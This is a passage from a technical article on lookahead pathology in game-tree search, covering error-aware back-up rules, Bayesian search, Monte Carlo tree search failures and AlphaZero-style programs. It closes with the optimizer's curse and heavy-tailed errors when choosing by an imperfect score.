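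In an example from Wilson and colleagues, Max chooses between two moves, A and B, and Min has two replies to each. Every evaluation has a 10% chance of being wrong. Both replies to A are evaluated as wins for Max, so the search concludes that A is a winning move. There is a 19% chance that at least one of those two evaluations is wrong, which would make the conclusion wrong too. Evaluating the position after A directly also gives a win for Max, with only a 10% chance of error, so the program keeps the direct evaluation.

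After B, one reply looks won for Max and the other for Min. Min would choose the second, so B looks like a losing move. This is wrong only if the program evaluated the first reply correctly and the second incorrectly, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. Here the search is slightly more reliable than the direct evaluation, so the program keeps the search result.

Max therefore appears to have one winning move. The program is wrong about the starting position only if A and B both lose, which has a probability of 0.10 × 0.91 = 9.1%. If the program had kept the 19% error for A, the probability would have been 17.3%.

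The estimated error at a position is never higher than the estimated error of evaluating that position directly. A deeper search can therefore make worse choices only if the error estimates are wrong.

### Results on board-splitting games and kalah

Wilson and colleagues tested EMM on 10,000 P-games of ten moves, with two or three moves per position. The evaluation function returned the true winner 90% of the time, with independent errors. As the search depth increased from 1 to 5, minimaxing and the product rule both chose worse moves, but EMM did not. However, the product rule had removed pathology in Nau's P-games, where the evaluation function was the share of winning squares. With that function, the product rule did slightly better than EMM, and both did much better than minimaxing.

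Zuckerman and colleagues compared EMM with minimaxing again on 5,000 P-games of 11 moves, using a function with a 20% error. At depth 7, EMM made over 20% more correct choices. Its accuracy dropped slightly between depths 7 and 9. The researchers attributed this to the program mistaking one type of position for another, and the drop disappeared when they gave the program the true types.

They also tested an evaluation function based on the share of winning squares, which classified a position as won if more than half the squares were winning. The estimated error was the share of squares that didn't match this classification. If 12 of 16 squares were winning, for example, the program treated the position as won with a 25% error. EMM avoided pathology with this function too, while minimaxing lost about 10% of its accuracy by depth 7. In N-games, where neighbouring positions are similar, the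 two methods performed about equally well.

Zuckerman and colleagues created games between these extremes by building an N-game board and then replacing each square, with probability m, by a random P-game square. At depth 5, with the artificial 20% error, EMM was better for every value of m and made 26% more correct choices when m was 1. When the evaluation function was the share of winning squares, EMM was better only from about m = 0.5. The artificial function suits EMM because the function's errors are independent, as EMM's formula assumes, so the second result is a better guide to ordinary evaluation functions.

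For kalah, Zuckerman and colleagues used the rules from the 2010 study, which had removed early endings, extra turns and variation in the number of moves. They generated 10,000 games for each search depth and had EMM and minimaxing play each starting board twice, taking turns moving first. EMM won more games at every depth. The program needed an error estimate for its evaluation function, which combined several features of good play. The researchers set this estimate to 20% everywhere, a figure they found by trial and error. The result shows that EMM can beat minimaxing when someone has tuned this number, but it doesn't show that a program can measure its own errors in a new game.

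### When every move looks lost

EMM's assumption of independent errors can do serious harm when a position has many moves. Suppose a chess player has lost a queen and has 30 legal moves. The evaluation function classifies the position as lost, and does the same after every move, each time with a 10% error. If these errors were independent, the probability that all 30 moves really lose would be only

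$$0.9^{30}\approx 4\%.$$

The 2009 algorithm reverses a backed-up value whose error exceeds 50%. It would therefore classify the position as won with a 4% error, and prefer that result to the direct evaluation, which has a 10% error. But all 30 moves look lost for the same reason, the missing queen, so they provide little separate evidence. At a 10% error, the reversal overrides the direct evaluation whenever there are at least 22 moves. The published P-game tests used only two or three moves per position.

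EMM also has trouble with pruning because its formula uses the errors of all the moves, including those alpha-beta would skip. It therefore cannot search as deeply as minimaxing in the same time. Zuckerman and colleagues conceded that this is a serious disadvantage in trees without pathological positions. In all their comparisons, both methods searched to the same depth.

### Combining evaluations from several levels

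EMM also discards information when it chooses between two evaluations. In the example above, the search and the direct evaluation both indicated that A wins, with errors of 19% and 10%. If these are independent pieces of evidence, their agreement makes a mistake much less likely:

$$\frac{0.19\times0.10}{0.19\times0.10+0.81\times0.90}\approx 2.5\%.$$

EMM would still record 10%. If the direct evaluation had instead indicated a loss, EMM would have recorded a loss with a 10% error, although the combined evidence gives a 32% chance that A wins.

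*Improved Decision-Making in Game Trees* (Delcher and Kasif, 1992) combines the evidence instead. Delcher and Kasif treated a game tree as a network of linked probabilities and used *belief propagation*, a standard method for updating such networks. Each position passes up the probability that it is a win, based on its own evaluation and on the positions below it. The time this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the tree, and they reported that the method significantly reduced pathology. Frank's survey of search methods based on decision theory, *Rational partial state-graph search*, describes a similar system by Othar Hansson and Andrew Mayer, which treated the evaluation of every position in the tree as evidence about its true value.

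If the function tends to misjudge a position and its successors together, their agreement is weaker evidence than the 2.5% figure implies. But using several levels still gives the program information that the leaves alone do not contain.

### A limit on rules that use only the leaves

This additional information matters because of a theorem whose proof Ingo Althöfer outlined in 1988. The theorem states that back-up rules that use only the values of a position's successors correct errors no better than minimaxing. It applies to trees where every won position has the same number of winning moves and the evaluation function is wrong equally often for won and lost positions.

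The result does not cover EMM or Delcher and Kasif's method, because both also evaluate positions above the leaves. It also does not contradict the product rule's success in Nau's P-games, where the number of winning moves varies and the evaluation function becomes more accurate near the end of the game. When Wilson and colleagues replaced that function with one that had the same error everywhere, the product rule became pathological. Althöfer's theorem would suggest this outcome, although P-games do not meet all its conditions.

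A better back-up rule therefore needs more information than a label of "won" or "lost" with a fixed error rate. The remaining methods use graded scores, which show how close the alternatives are, or distributions, which also show how uncertain each score is.

### One good move or several

Minimaxing gives a position the same value whether it has one excellent move or five. Five are safer, because the program may have misjudged any of them. James Slagle and John Dixon built this idea into their *M and N procedure* in 1970. The value of a position where Max moves depends on its M highest-valued moves, and the value of a position where Min moves depends on its N lowest-valued ones. When M and N are both 1, the procedure is the same as minimaxing. Slagle and Dixon found that a kalah program using the procedure played significantly better than one that minimaxed.

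The theory in *Error Propagation in Game Trees* makes the advantage of alternatives precise. A strategy for Max specifies one move wherever Max is to play and allows every reply by Min. It proves a win if all the leaves it can reach are wins. If Max has several winning strategies with no leaves in common, the program misreads the position as lost only if it misreads at least one leaf in each of them. The largest number of such separate strategies, n, follows from a simple count:

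$$n(s)=\begin{cases}1\text{ or }0 & \text{if } s \text{ is a won or lost leaf},\\[2pt] \sum_{s'} n(s') & \text{if Max is to move at } s,\\[2pt] \min_{s'} n(s') & \text{if Min is to move at } s.\end{cases}$$

This number is also the smallest number of mistakes that can make the win look like a loss. Suppose Max has two moves, Min has two replies to each, and the evaluation function is wrong about 1% of leaves. If only one of Max's moves wins, and Min has one good reply to the other, a single mistake can hide the win, and the program mistakes the position for a loss about 2% of the time. If both moves win, hiding the win takes two mistakes, which happens only about 0.04% of the time.

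Rivest (1988), in *Game Tree Searching by Min / Max Approximation*, replaced the maximum with a smooth function that all the moves can influence. For n positive scores a₁ to aₙ, the *generalized mean* is

$$M_p(a)=\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. It approaches the highest score as p increases and the lowest as p becomes more negative. For scores of 10, 21, 29 and 32, the mean is 23.0 with p = 1, 28.3 with p = 8 and 30.7 with p = 32.

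With p = 10, a position with moves worth 40 and 35 gets a value of 38.2, and one with moves worth 40 and 30 gets 37.5. Minimaxing would give both a value of 40. But the generalized mean gives 40 to a position whose only move is worth 40, so adding a second good move lowers its value. The formula reliably rewards good alternatives only when the positions being compared have the same number of moves.

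Rivest mainly wanted to decide where to search next. A small change in the second-best score changes a generalized mean but not a maximum. The program can therefore calculate how sensitive the value at the top of the tree is to each leaf, and look further ahead from the leaf with the most influence. In the example with four scores and p = 32, raising the best score by a small amount raises the mean by 90% of that amount. Raising the second-best score raises the mean by 4% of the increase, and raising either of the other two has almost no effect.

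The experiments tested the means only as a way to guide the search. To save time, Rivest's program backed up values by ordinary minimaxing and used an approximation of the sensitivities to choose where to search. It played 980 games of Connect-Four against a program using alpha-beta, half with a limit on the number of moves each program could try while searching and half with a time limit. With equal numbers of moves, Rivest's program won 249 games and lost 190. With equal time, it won 186 and lost 239, because it could try only about 800 moves a second while alpha-beta tried 3,500. Rivest assumed that the game was not pathological and left open how the method would work in a pathological game.

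### Passing up a whole distribution

A generalized mean has one setting, p, for how much to trust all the scores, but scores may be much more reliable for some positions than for others. Hans Berliner's 1979 B* algorithm instead gives each position an optimistic and a pessimistic value. The program searches until one move's pessimistic value is at least as good as every other move's optimistic value.

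B* can take a long time when two ranges barely overlap. Suppose move A is worth between 40 and 60 and move B between 35 and 42. B could still be better, so B* keeps searching. If all values within each range are equally likely and the two moves' values are independent, the probability that B is better is only 1.4%. Andrew Palay's probabilistic version of B* passes distributions up the tree instead of ranges, so the program can stop once the remaining doubt is small enough. Palay applied it to tactical chess positions.

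Pearl's probabilities describe uncertainty about who would win with perfect play, whereas Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald used distributions to describe uncertainty about what the program's estimate will be after more search. Frank considers this change a fundamental insight, because a player can act only on the information it has when it must choose.

Baum's *On Optimal Game Tree Propagation for Imperfect Players* uses the same idea to explain when minimaxing and the product rule are appropriate. At the top of the tree, the player must move now, using current estimates, so choosing the highest is right. Near the bottom, both players will have searched further before they choose, so a rule closer to the product rule is better. Baum derived a formula for all levels and found that it beat both minimaxing and the product rule in kalah. This fits the earlier finding that averaging the two rules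 often worked better than either alone.

### Baum and Smith's Bayesian search

*A Bayesian-Approach to Relevance in Game Playing* (Baum and Smith, 1997) develops this approach into a complete search method. The evaluation function gives each leaf a distribution over the values that further search might produce. The program passes these distributions up the tree and also uses them to decide which leaves to explore. Frank describes the method in detail, working from an early draft.

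Let V_i be the later estimate for move i, and let F_i(x) be the probability that it is no higher than x. If Max will choose the move with the highest later estimate, the position's value is no higher than x only if every move's estimate is. If the estimates are independent,

$$F(x)=\prod_i F_i(x)\quad\text{where Max moves},\qquad 1-F(x)=\prod_i\big(1-F_i(x)\big)\quad\text{where Min moves}.$$

Baum and Smith represent each distribution as a list of possible values and their probabilities. The program can then combine the lists exactly, without assuming any particular shape such as a normal distribution.

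Suppose Max moves next in two positions, A and B. Position A has one good move, currently estimated at 0.60. Position B has three, each estimated at 0.58. Further search will raise or lower each estimate by 0.20 with equal probability, independently of the others.

| Position | Estimates now | Possible estimates later | Minimaxing | Expected value from the distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.40 or 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
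| B | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 | 0.38 or 0.78 for each | 0.58 | 0.73 |

Minimaxing ranks A above B. But in B, the best later estimate will be 0.78 unless all three estimates fall, which has a probability of 1/8. The expected value is therefore ⅞ × 0.78 + ⅛ × 0.38 = 0.73. B has this advantage because the player can choose a move after learning more. If all three moves depend on the same attack, their estimates rise or fall together, the advantage disappears, and B is worth only 0.58. If the estimates move together in a share f of cases and independently in the rest, B is worth 0.73 − 0.15f and remains the better position until f reaches about 87%.

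Both earlier rules are special cases of this formula. If further search would never change an estimate, each distribution contains a single value, and the formula gives the minimax value. If further search would reveal every true result, each estimate would become a certain win or a certain loss, and the formula would give the product rule. Real searches fall between these cases.

The distributions at the leaves come from data. For chess, the draft proposed sorting positions into classes and fitting an evaluation function for each class to the results of well-played games. The program would then play many games and record how much deeper search changed its evaluations in each class. Recording these changes is easier than finding out which positions are truly won, but it would miss any error that deeper search does not correct. Baum and Smith also assumed that the exact amount of further search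 makes little difference, so one distribution is enough for all depths.

The search also uses these distributions to decide which leaves to explore. Russell and Wefald had valued exploring a leaf by how much it would improve the choice of move if the program moved immediately afterwards. Their program played much better than alpha-beta when both examined the same number of positions, but this rule makes it stop too early. If the values of two leaves would both have to change to alter the choice, exploring either one alone appears worthless.

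Baum and Smith instead considered how much the program could gain from learning the values of all the leaves. They treated a leaf as important if exploring it was likely to change this potential gain substantially in either direction. A large increase means that more search is worthwhile, and a large decrease means that the program can stop searching and move. To keep the calculation manageable, they added up the importance of separate leaves, although they had proved that no such sum can be exactly right. They argued that this error affects only where the program searches, not how it evaluates the resulting tree.

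Recalculating the whole tree after exploring each leaf would be very slow, so the program explores a fixed fraction of the leaves between recalculations. Frank reports an estimate that, in chess, growing the tree this way takes 2.2 times as long as evaluating the final tree once. The total time is still proportional to the size of the tree. But when the program should be following a single long sequence of forced moves, it also spends time on other leaves.

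### Why chess programs kept minimaxing

These methods solve a problem that chess programs rarely have. Like the product rule, they also have to help more than the extra depth a program could reach by pruning. This is hard to achieve. In Rivest's experiments, even a search that made better use of each move it tried lost when both programs had the same time. These methods also have to keep the tree in memory, while alpha-beta can discard most positions once it has examined them.

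Reliable error estimates are hard to obtain too. Kaindl and colleagues left EMM out of their comparison of back-up rules because chess programs rarely have the estimates it requires. They note that *Deep Blue* and later chess programs used minimaxing.

However, information about errors has proved useful within minimaxing. Buro's *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning* describes ProbCut, a method from the Othello program Logistello, which beat the human world champion 6–0 in 1997. The program learns from data how closely the result of a shallow search predicts that of a deeper one. It skips the deeper search when the shallow result is so good or so bad that searching deeper would almost certainly not affect the choice of move. ProbCut made the program stronger than an alpha-beta search that followed every move to the same depth. ProbCut uses the error estimates only to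 save time, and still backs up a single number by minimaxing.

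## Does Monte Carlo tree search avoid the problem?

Since the mid-2000s, many strong game programs have used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds its tree one position at a time and backs up averages instead of maximums and minimums. It first succeeded at the board game Go, where minimaxing had failed because positions have very many legal moves and nobody could write a good evaluation function.

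### One iteration

The program repeats the same four steps thousands of times. *Minibal* (2026), a paper on game-playing agents, lists them under their usual names:

1. *Selection.* The program starts at the current position and follows moves already in its tree, using a formula to pick each one.
2. *Expansion.* When it reaches a position outside the tree, it adds that position.
3. *Simulation.* It estimates the new position's value. Early programs played random moves to the end of the game and recorded the result. Later ones often use an evaluation function instead.
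4. *Backpropagation.* It adds the estimate to the average of every position on the path.

The best-known selection formula is *UCT* (Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees), which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006. At position s, the program follows the move a with the highest value of

$$\bar Q(s,a)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n(s)}{n(s,a)}} .$$

Here Q̄(s, a) is the average result so far for the player to move, n(s) is the number of visits to s, n(s, a) is the number of times the program has tried a in s, and c controls how much it explores. The program tries untried moves first.

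Suppose the program has visited a position 100 times. It has tried move A 80 times, with an average of 0.60, and move B 20 times, with an average of 0.50. If c is 0.4, the formula gives 0.696 for A and 0.692 for B, so the program tries A again. If c is 0.5, the formula gives 0.72 for A and 0.74 for B, so the program tries B.

### From averages to minimax values

One misjudged leaf can decide a minimax value, but an error of 1 point in one result shifts an average of 100 results by only 0.01. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), which introduced the program AlphaZero, argues that the large, odd errors a neural network can make tend to cancel in an average, whereas minimaxing carries the biggest ones to the top of the tree.

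The selection formula, however, sends more visits to moves that look good, so those moves count for more in the averages. In the example from the first section, move A had replies worth 3 and 5 points to White, and move B had replies worth 2 and 9. With equal visits to all four replies, the averages are 4 for A and 5.5 for B, which wrongly favours B. But as the search continues, it visits Black's better replies, worth 3 and 2, more often. Once those replies receive more than 80% of the visits, A has the higher average, and the averages approach the minimax values of 3 and 2.

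Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT finds the best move if it runs long enough, but that guarantee depends on reaching the end of the game. Until the search gets there, UCT concentrates its visits on moves with high estimates, including moves it has overestimated. Its averages therefore move towards the minimax values of imperfect scores and could have the same faults.

Near-minimax values are not necessarily a disadvantage. In *Trade-Offs in Sampling-Based Adversarial Planning*, Ramanujan and Selman (2011) compared a version of UCT that backed up averages with one that backed up maximums and minimums. Both played kalah and used the difference in captured seeds as the evaluation function. They were about equal with 500 iterations, and the minimaxing version did better as the number of iterations grew. With random playouts, which are much noisier, averaging worked better for positions with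 few visits and minimaxing for those with many, as Rémi Coulom had found in 2006.

Ramanujan and Selman also looked for ordinary pathology in the opening phase of kalah, where a search reaches few finished games. Under the normal rules, a minimax program that searched at least two moves deeper always played significantly better. They reproduced the pathology that Nau and colleagues had found under altered rules, but it disappeared when they made the evaluations more accurate deeper in the tree.

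### Games where one slip loses

Nguyen and Ramanujan tested UCT for pathology in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*. They built artificial games from the top down, so that a program could search very large trees whose true values were known. Every move from a lost position loses. If the player to move can win, one randomly chosen move keeps the win, and each of the others loses with probability γ, the *critical rate*. No move is a mistake when γ = 0, while at γ = 1 every won position has exactly one winning move, as in Nau's trees G(1, n).

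At γ = 1, averaging alone cannot prevent pathology. Suppose each position has two moves, and Max must choose between a winning and a losing one. At every level below them, the winning move leads to exactly one more position that Max can win. Four levels down, Max can win 6 of the 16 positions after the winning move and 5 of the 16 after the losing move. Ten levels down, the counts are 342 and 341 out of 1,024. If the evaluation function gets 10% of positions wrong, its errors soon obscure a difference of one position.

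The following table compares minimaxing with an even average of the positions at the deepest level.

| Levels searched below each move | Decision accuracy, averaging | Decision accuracy, minimaxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 81.0% | 82.8% |
| 4 | 68.1% | 73.2% |
| 6 | 59.3% | 63.7% |
| 10 | 52.4% | 52.8% |

Averaging does cancel errors, but not quickly enough. With b moves per position, each extra level multiplies the difference between the two averages by

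$$k=1-\gamma\left(1-\frac1b\right),$$

while random errors in the averages shrink only by a factor of √b. The errors therefore fade relative to the difference only if k√b is greater than 1. With ten moves per position, k√b is 0.32 at γ = 1, 0.60 at γ = 0.9 and 1.74 at γ = 0.5.

UCT averages evenly only if c is enormous. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that at γ = 1 it becomes pathological, even with perfect evaluations, if

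$$c\ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{N^3}{2\ln N}},$$

where N is the number of iterations. For 1,000 iterations, c would have to be about 8,500, thousands of times larger than the values programmers use. The claim about perfect evaluations also needs a qualification. The winning move keeps its lead of one position per level, so a search that had covered every level completely would still choose correctly. Its choice becomes unreliable when it has covered only part of the deepest level.

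The experiments are more informative because they used smaller values of c and imperfect evaluations. To model the errors, Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled chess positions in two ways, taking about 100,000 with each method, and recorded Stockfish 13's score for each position without searching. They sorted these scores into "won" and "lost" groups according to the result of a 20-move search. They then gave each position in the artificial games a random score from the group that matched its true value. They repeated this with scores from an Othello program.

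For each combination of critical rate, branching factor, evaluation function and c, they generated 500 games, each 50 moves long, and ran UCT for 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 iterations. They divided the decision accuracy at each number of iterations by the accuracy at 10 iterations, so a ratio below 1 meant that more search had made decisions less accurate. For example, a fall from 80% to 60% would give a ratio of 0.75.

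- At γ = 1, more search lowered accuracy for every branching factor, evaluation function and value of c in the main experiment. The effect persisted in games of 200 and 2,000 moves.
- At γ = 0.9, the harm was clearest with many moves per position and a high c.
- At γ = 0.5, there was almost none.

Minimax was also pathological in these games, especially when γ was at least 0.7, even though the evaluation function could return many different scores. The scores came from the same two groups at every depth, so the function confused wins with losses equally often throughout the tree, as in Nau's early theorem.

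UCT showed little or no pathology in P-games, where minimax search is pathological. These P-games were much smaller than the games in which UCT was pathological, with either 20 moves and a branching factor of 2 or 8 moves and a branching factor of 5. Nguyen and Ramanujan concluded that UCT becomes pathological only in large games with a more intricate structure.

They tried to show that chess has such a structure by measuring critical rates in four samples of about 20,000 positions each. In roughly 40% to 50% of positions, the rate was above 0.9. But they counted a position as won or lost according to whether a deep Stockfish search scored it above or below zero. In a nearly equal position, a move that lowers the score by a fraction of a pawn can then count as turning a win into a loss, even if the true result is a draw before and after it. The measurement therefore probably makes chess look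 less forgiving than it is. They left open whether UCT is pathological in any real game.

### Search traps in chess

UCT was much less successful in chess than in Go. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, attributed this to *search traps*, positions that a player enters by one careless move and in which the opponent can force a quick win. (Pearl's traps are instead positions where the game has already ended.) In a level-k trap, the win takes k plies (moves by either player). In about 12% of positions 47 plies into grandmaster games, a single move could lead into a trap of level 5 or less.

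A minimax search of depth k + 1 always finds a level-k trap. The researchers gave UCT the same number of positions to examine and recorded its average value for the move into the trap. The correct value was −1, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

| Trap | UCT's value for its preferred move | UCT's value for the move into the trap |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
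| Level 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| Level 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| Level 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

Each row comes from a single position, but a second test showed that a lack of visits did not fully explain the problem. When UCT started inside the level-3 trap, it soon evaluated the position as lost. When it started inside the level-5 and level-7 traps, its value typically stayed above −0.15 even after it had examined ten times as many positions as minimaxing needed. In the level-5 trap, nearly 70% of its iterations searched deeper than the forced win.

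Averages are also slow to recover from early mistakes. In *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012), the same researchers calculated how many consecutive wins UCT needs to raise a position's average from v to τ after n visits:

$$n\,\frac{\tau-v}{1-\tau}.$$

If the average is 0 after 1,000 visits, raising it to 0.7 takes about 2,333 wins in a row. In artificial trees where Max's winning plan was short and Min's was long, UCT took about 560 iterations to identify the win if its first samples favoured the right move, and 3,800 if they favoured the wrong one.

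These results show slow improvement, not pathology. A program that misses a trap with both 10,000 and 100,000 iterations gains nothing from the extra search, but its choice is no worse. In a pathological case, it would avoid the trap with 10,000 iterations and enter it with 100,000.

### A tree that takes almost forever

The most extreme delays occur on a single-player tree that Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, designed to mislead UCT. In a version ten moves deep, the player can stop at the first move for a reward of 0.9 or continue. Stopping at the second move gives 0.8, at the third 0.7, and so on down to 0 at the tenth. Continuing all ten times gives 1.

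UCT keeps returning to the reward of 0.9 because every reward it has found beyond that point is lower. The same thing happens at each later choice, and the delays compound. For a tree of depth D, the number of iterations before UCT first finds the best reward grows at least as fast as a tower of exponentials whose height is roughly proportional to D.

*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects an oversight in the original proof and extends the result to AlphaZero's selection formula. With 20 moves and typical settings, the bound is at least 2^256 iterations, or about 10^77. The paper gives 2^2048, but that follows from its formula only if the base-2 logarithm is replaced with a natural one. Checking every path would take about a million iterations. The bound does not apply to a program that never revisits a finished line.

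Here too, the program picks the 0.9 from the start and keeps picking it, so its choice does not get worse. Coquelin and Munos suggested more exploration as a remedy, especially near the top of the tree. But in the games of Nguyen and Ramanujan, more exploration tended to make pathology worse, so a setting that protects against one failure can cause the other.

### How AlphaZero-type programs gain from search

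AlphaZero replaced random playouts with a neural network that learned by playing against itself. For each new position, the network estimates the result and assigns every move a *prior*, the probability that a search would favour it. The program then follows the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)},$$

where P(s, a) is the prior, Q(s, a) the average value, and N(s) and N(s, a) the numbers of visits. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes the same method in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor, which also scores checkmates and draws exactly instead of using the network.

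In ordinary chess, more search makes such programs much stronger. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small network for two and a half days and tested it in 100 games against Stockfish 13 for each rating.

| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| None, network's first choice | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
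| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The gains diminish, as they do for Stockfish, but even the last tenfold increase in search raises the rating by more than the uncertainty of about 50 points in each rating. The runs with the two largest budgets also did several searches in parallel, which can make each one less useful. Search can partly replace training. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites a result by Jones that programs for the board game Hex can trade search for training, or the reverse, at a predictable rate.

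More search can also fail to correct a weakness in the network. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, a superhuman Go program of this type. The attacking program won 95.7% of games when KataGo made 4,096 visits per move, and 72% against a slightly different version that made ten million. Developers later trained KataGo against such attacks, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports a new attacker that won 56% of games at 65,536 visits per move. The attackers' win rates fell as KataGo searched more, but very slowly.

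### Cases where more search hurt

One possible case of pathology comes from *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026). A program that combined a neural network with search played Go on a 13 × 13 board against the same network without search.

| Simulations per move | Win rate against the network alone |
|---|---|
| 100 | 83.1% ± 4.0 |
| 200 | 84.3% ± 3.8 |
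| 400 | 63.0% ± 4.5 |
| 800 | 65.8% ± 10.9 |
| 1,600 | 77.8% ± 7.2 |

If the stated margins are right, the drop between 200 and 400 simulations is too large to dismiss as noise. But the win rate partly recovered, and search beat the network alone at every budget. The program was also weak, winning less than 2% of games against KataGo at its lowest setting. A second program in the study guided its search with hand-style rules, and its win rate over those rules alone rose from 85.8% to about 93%. The decline may therefore come from the first program's network rather than from Go or averaging.

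A clearer decline appears when Leela Chess Zero starts without its queen against a weaker opponent. In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) measured its win rate against a fixed opponent and compared the usual search with a modified one.

| Positions searched per move | Usual search | Modified search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43% | 36.76% |
| 800 | 35.25% | 57.81% |
| 20,000 | 25.40% | 81.73% |

Joshi gives similar limits for smaller handicaps. The usual search works best at about 10,000 positions in games played without a rook and 20,000 without a knight.

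The cause is different from the one in Beal's and Nau's models. Without a queen, Leela is almost certainly lost against perfect play whatever it does, so it has no correct move to miss. Its only chance is that the opponent makes a mistake. A larger search finds the best reply to every trick, so it rejects tricks that would have worked on this opponent. The modified search stops updating the opponent's choices after a set number of visits and keeps sampling replies in the proportions reached by then. Leela still searches deeply for its own moves, but it models the opponent as searching less deeply.

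## When does choosing by an imperfect score make the choice worse?

A game program picks the move with the highest score, and people choose the same way when they rely on an imperfect measure. An employer may hire the applicant with the best test result, or a company may fund the project with the highest forecast profit. The score is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the chooser wants. Comparing more options takes more effort, as searching deeper does, and it also makes it more likely that an error in the scores determines the choice.

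### The optimizer's curse

In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler showed that someone who always picks the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed. They called this the *optimizer's curse*. It occurs even when the estimates are *unbiased*, meaning that the error in each one is zero on average.

Suppose three projects are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so choosing the project with the highest estimate leads to an average shortfall of 0.85. With ten projects, the average shortfall is 1.54.

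Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. The winner's estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate exceeds its own. This difference averages zero for the best option, so it averages zero or more for the winner.

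The disappointment is smaller when the estimates share their errors. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time. If both are always wrong in the same direction, this happens only 50% of the time, and the estimate for the chosen option is right on average.

Large differences between the options also help, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced figures from a faulty simulation. If three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported, and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. If they are worth −2, 0 and 2, the average disappointment is 0.21 and the best option is chosen 92% of the time.

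### Larger errors but better choices

In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse makes the estimate for the chosen option too optimistic but does not make the choice a bad one.

Suppose the true values of the options are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each score is the true value plus independent noise from the same distribution. Someone picks the option with the highest score.

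| Number of options | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value | Average true value of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

True value and noise contribute equally to the score, so on average half of a high score is noise. Going from 10 options to 100 raises the overestimate from 1.09 to 1.77, but it raises the winner's true value by the same amount, so the choice improves even though the estimate becomes less accurate.

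In general, if the true values have variance σ_V² and the noise has variance σ_X², an option with score u is worth on average

$$E[V\mid U=u]=\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}\,u .$$

Someone who knows both variances can use this formula to correct the scores. In the example it halves all of them, which removes the disappointment but leaves their order unchanged, so the same option wins. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian corrections of this kind. Ben-Haim objects that the decision-maker may have no good way to learn the distributions.

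### When some scores are less reliable

The correction can change the choice when the noise differs between options. Suppose one option is certainly worth 1 and has a score of exactly 1. It competes with n options that are worth 0 but whose scores have standard normal noise. At least one of them scores above 1 with probability

$$1-\Phi(1)^n ,$$

where Φ(1) ≈ 0.841 is the probability that a standard normal variable is below 1. A single rival wins 16% of the time. With ten rivals, the good option loses 82% of the time.

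Unequal noise is only part of the reason the choice gets worse, because every added option is also worse than the first. If the good option's score were as noisy as the others, it would still lose 24% of the time to one rival and 68% of the time to ten. With an exact score, it loses less often to one rival but more often to ten, because noise can no longer raise its score above the highest of theirs.

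In a fairer test, all the options come from the same population. Suppose the true values are standard normal, as before, but 1% of the scores have noise with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, and nobody knows which ones.

| Number of options | Winner's average true value, all scores reliable | Winner's average true value, 1% unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
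| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.2 |

Choosing among 1,000 options gives a worse result than choosing among 10. Ten options rarely include one with an unreliable score, but 1,000 include about ten, and the highest of those unreliable scores usually exceeds every reliable one. When an option's score is unreliable, its true value averages only 1/101 of that score, so the chosen option is barely better than one picked at random.

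### Errors with heavy tails

Some error distributions produce occasional huge mistakes without any hidden group of unreliable scores. An error X is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential function:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\,P(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every } t>0 .$$

Suppose an option has a score of 10, which is its true value plus an error. If true values and errors are both standard normal, a true value of 5 with an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a true value of 0 with an error of 10. If large errors instead follow a power law, with a density proportional to x⁻⁴, an error of 5 is only 16 times as likely as an error of 10. A true value of 5 is still about 270,000 times less likely than one near 0, so the high score almost certainly comes from an ordinary option with a huge error.

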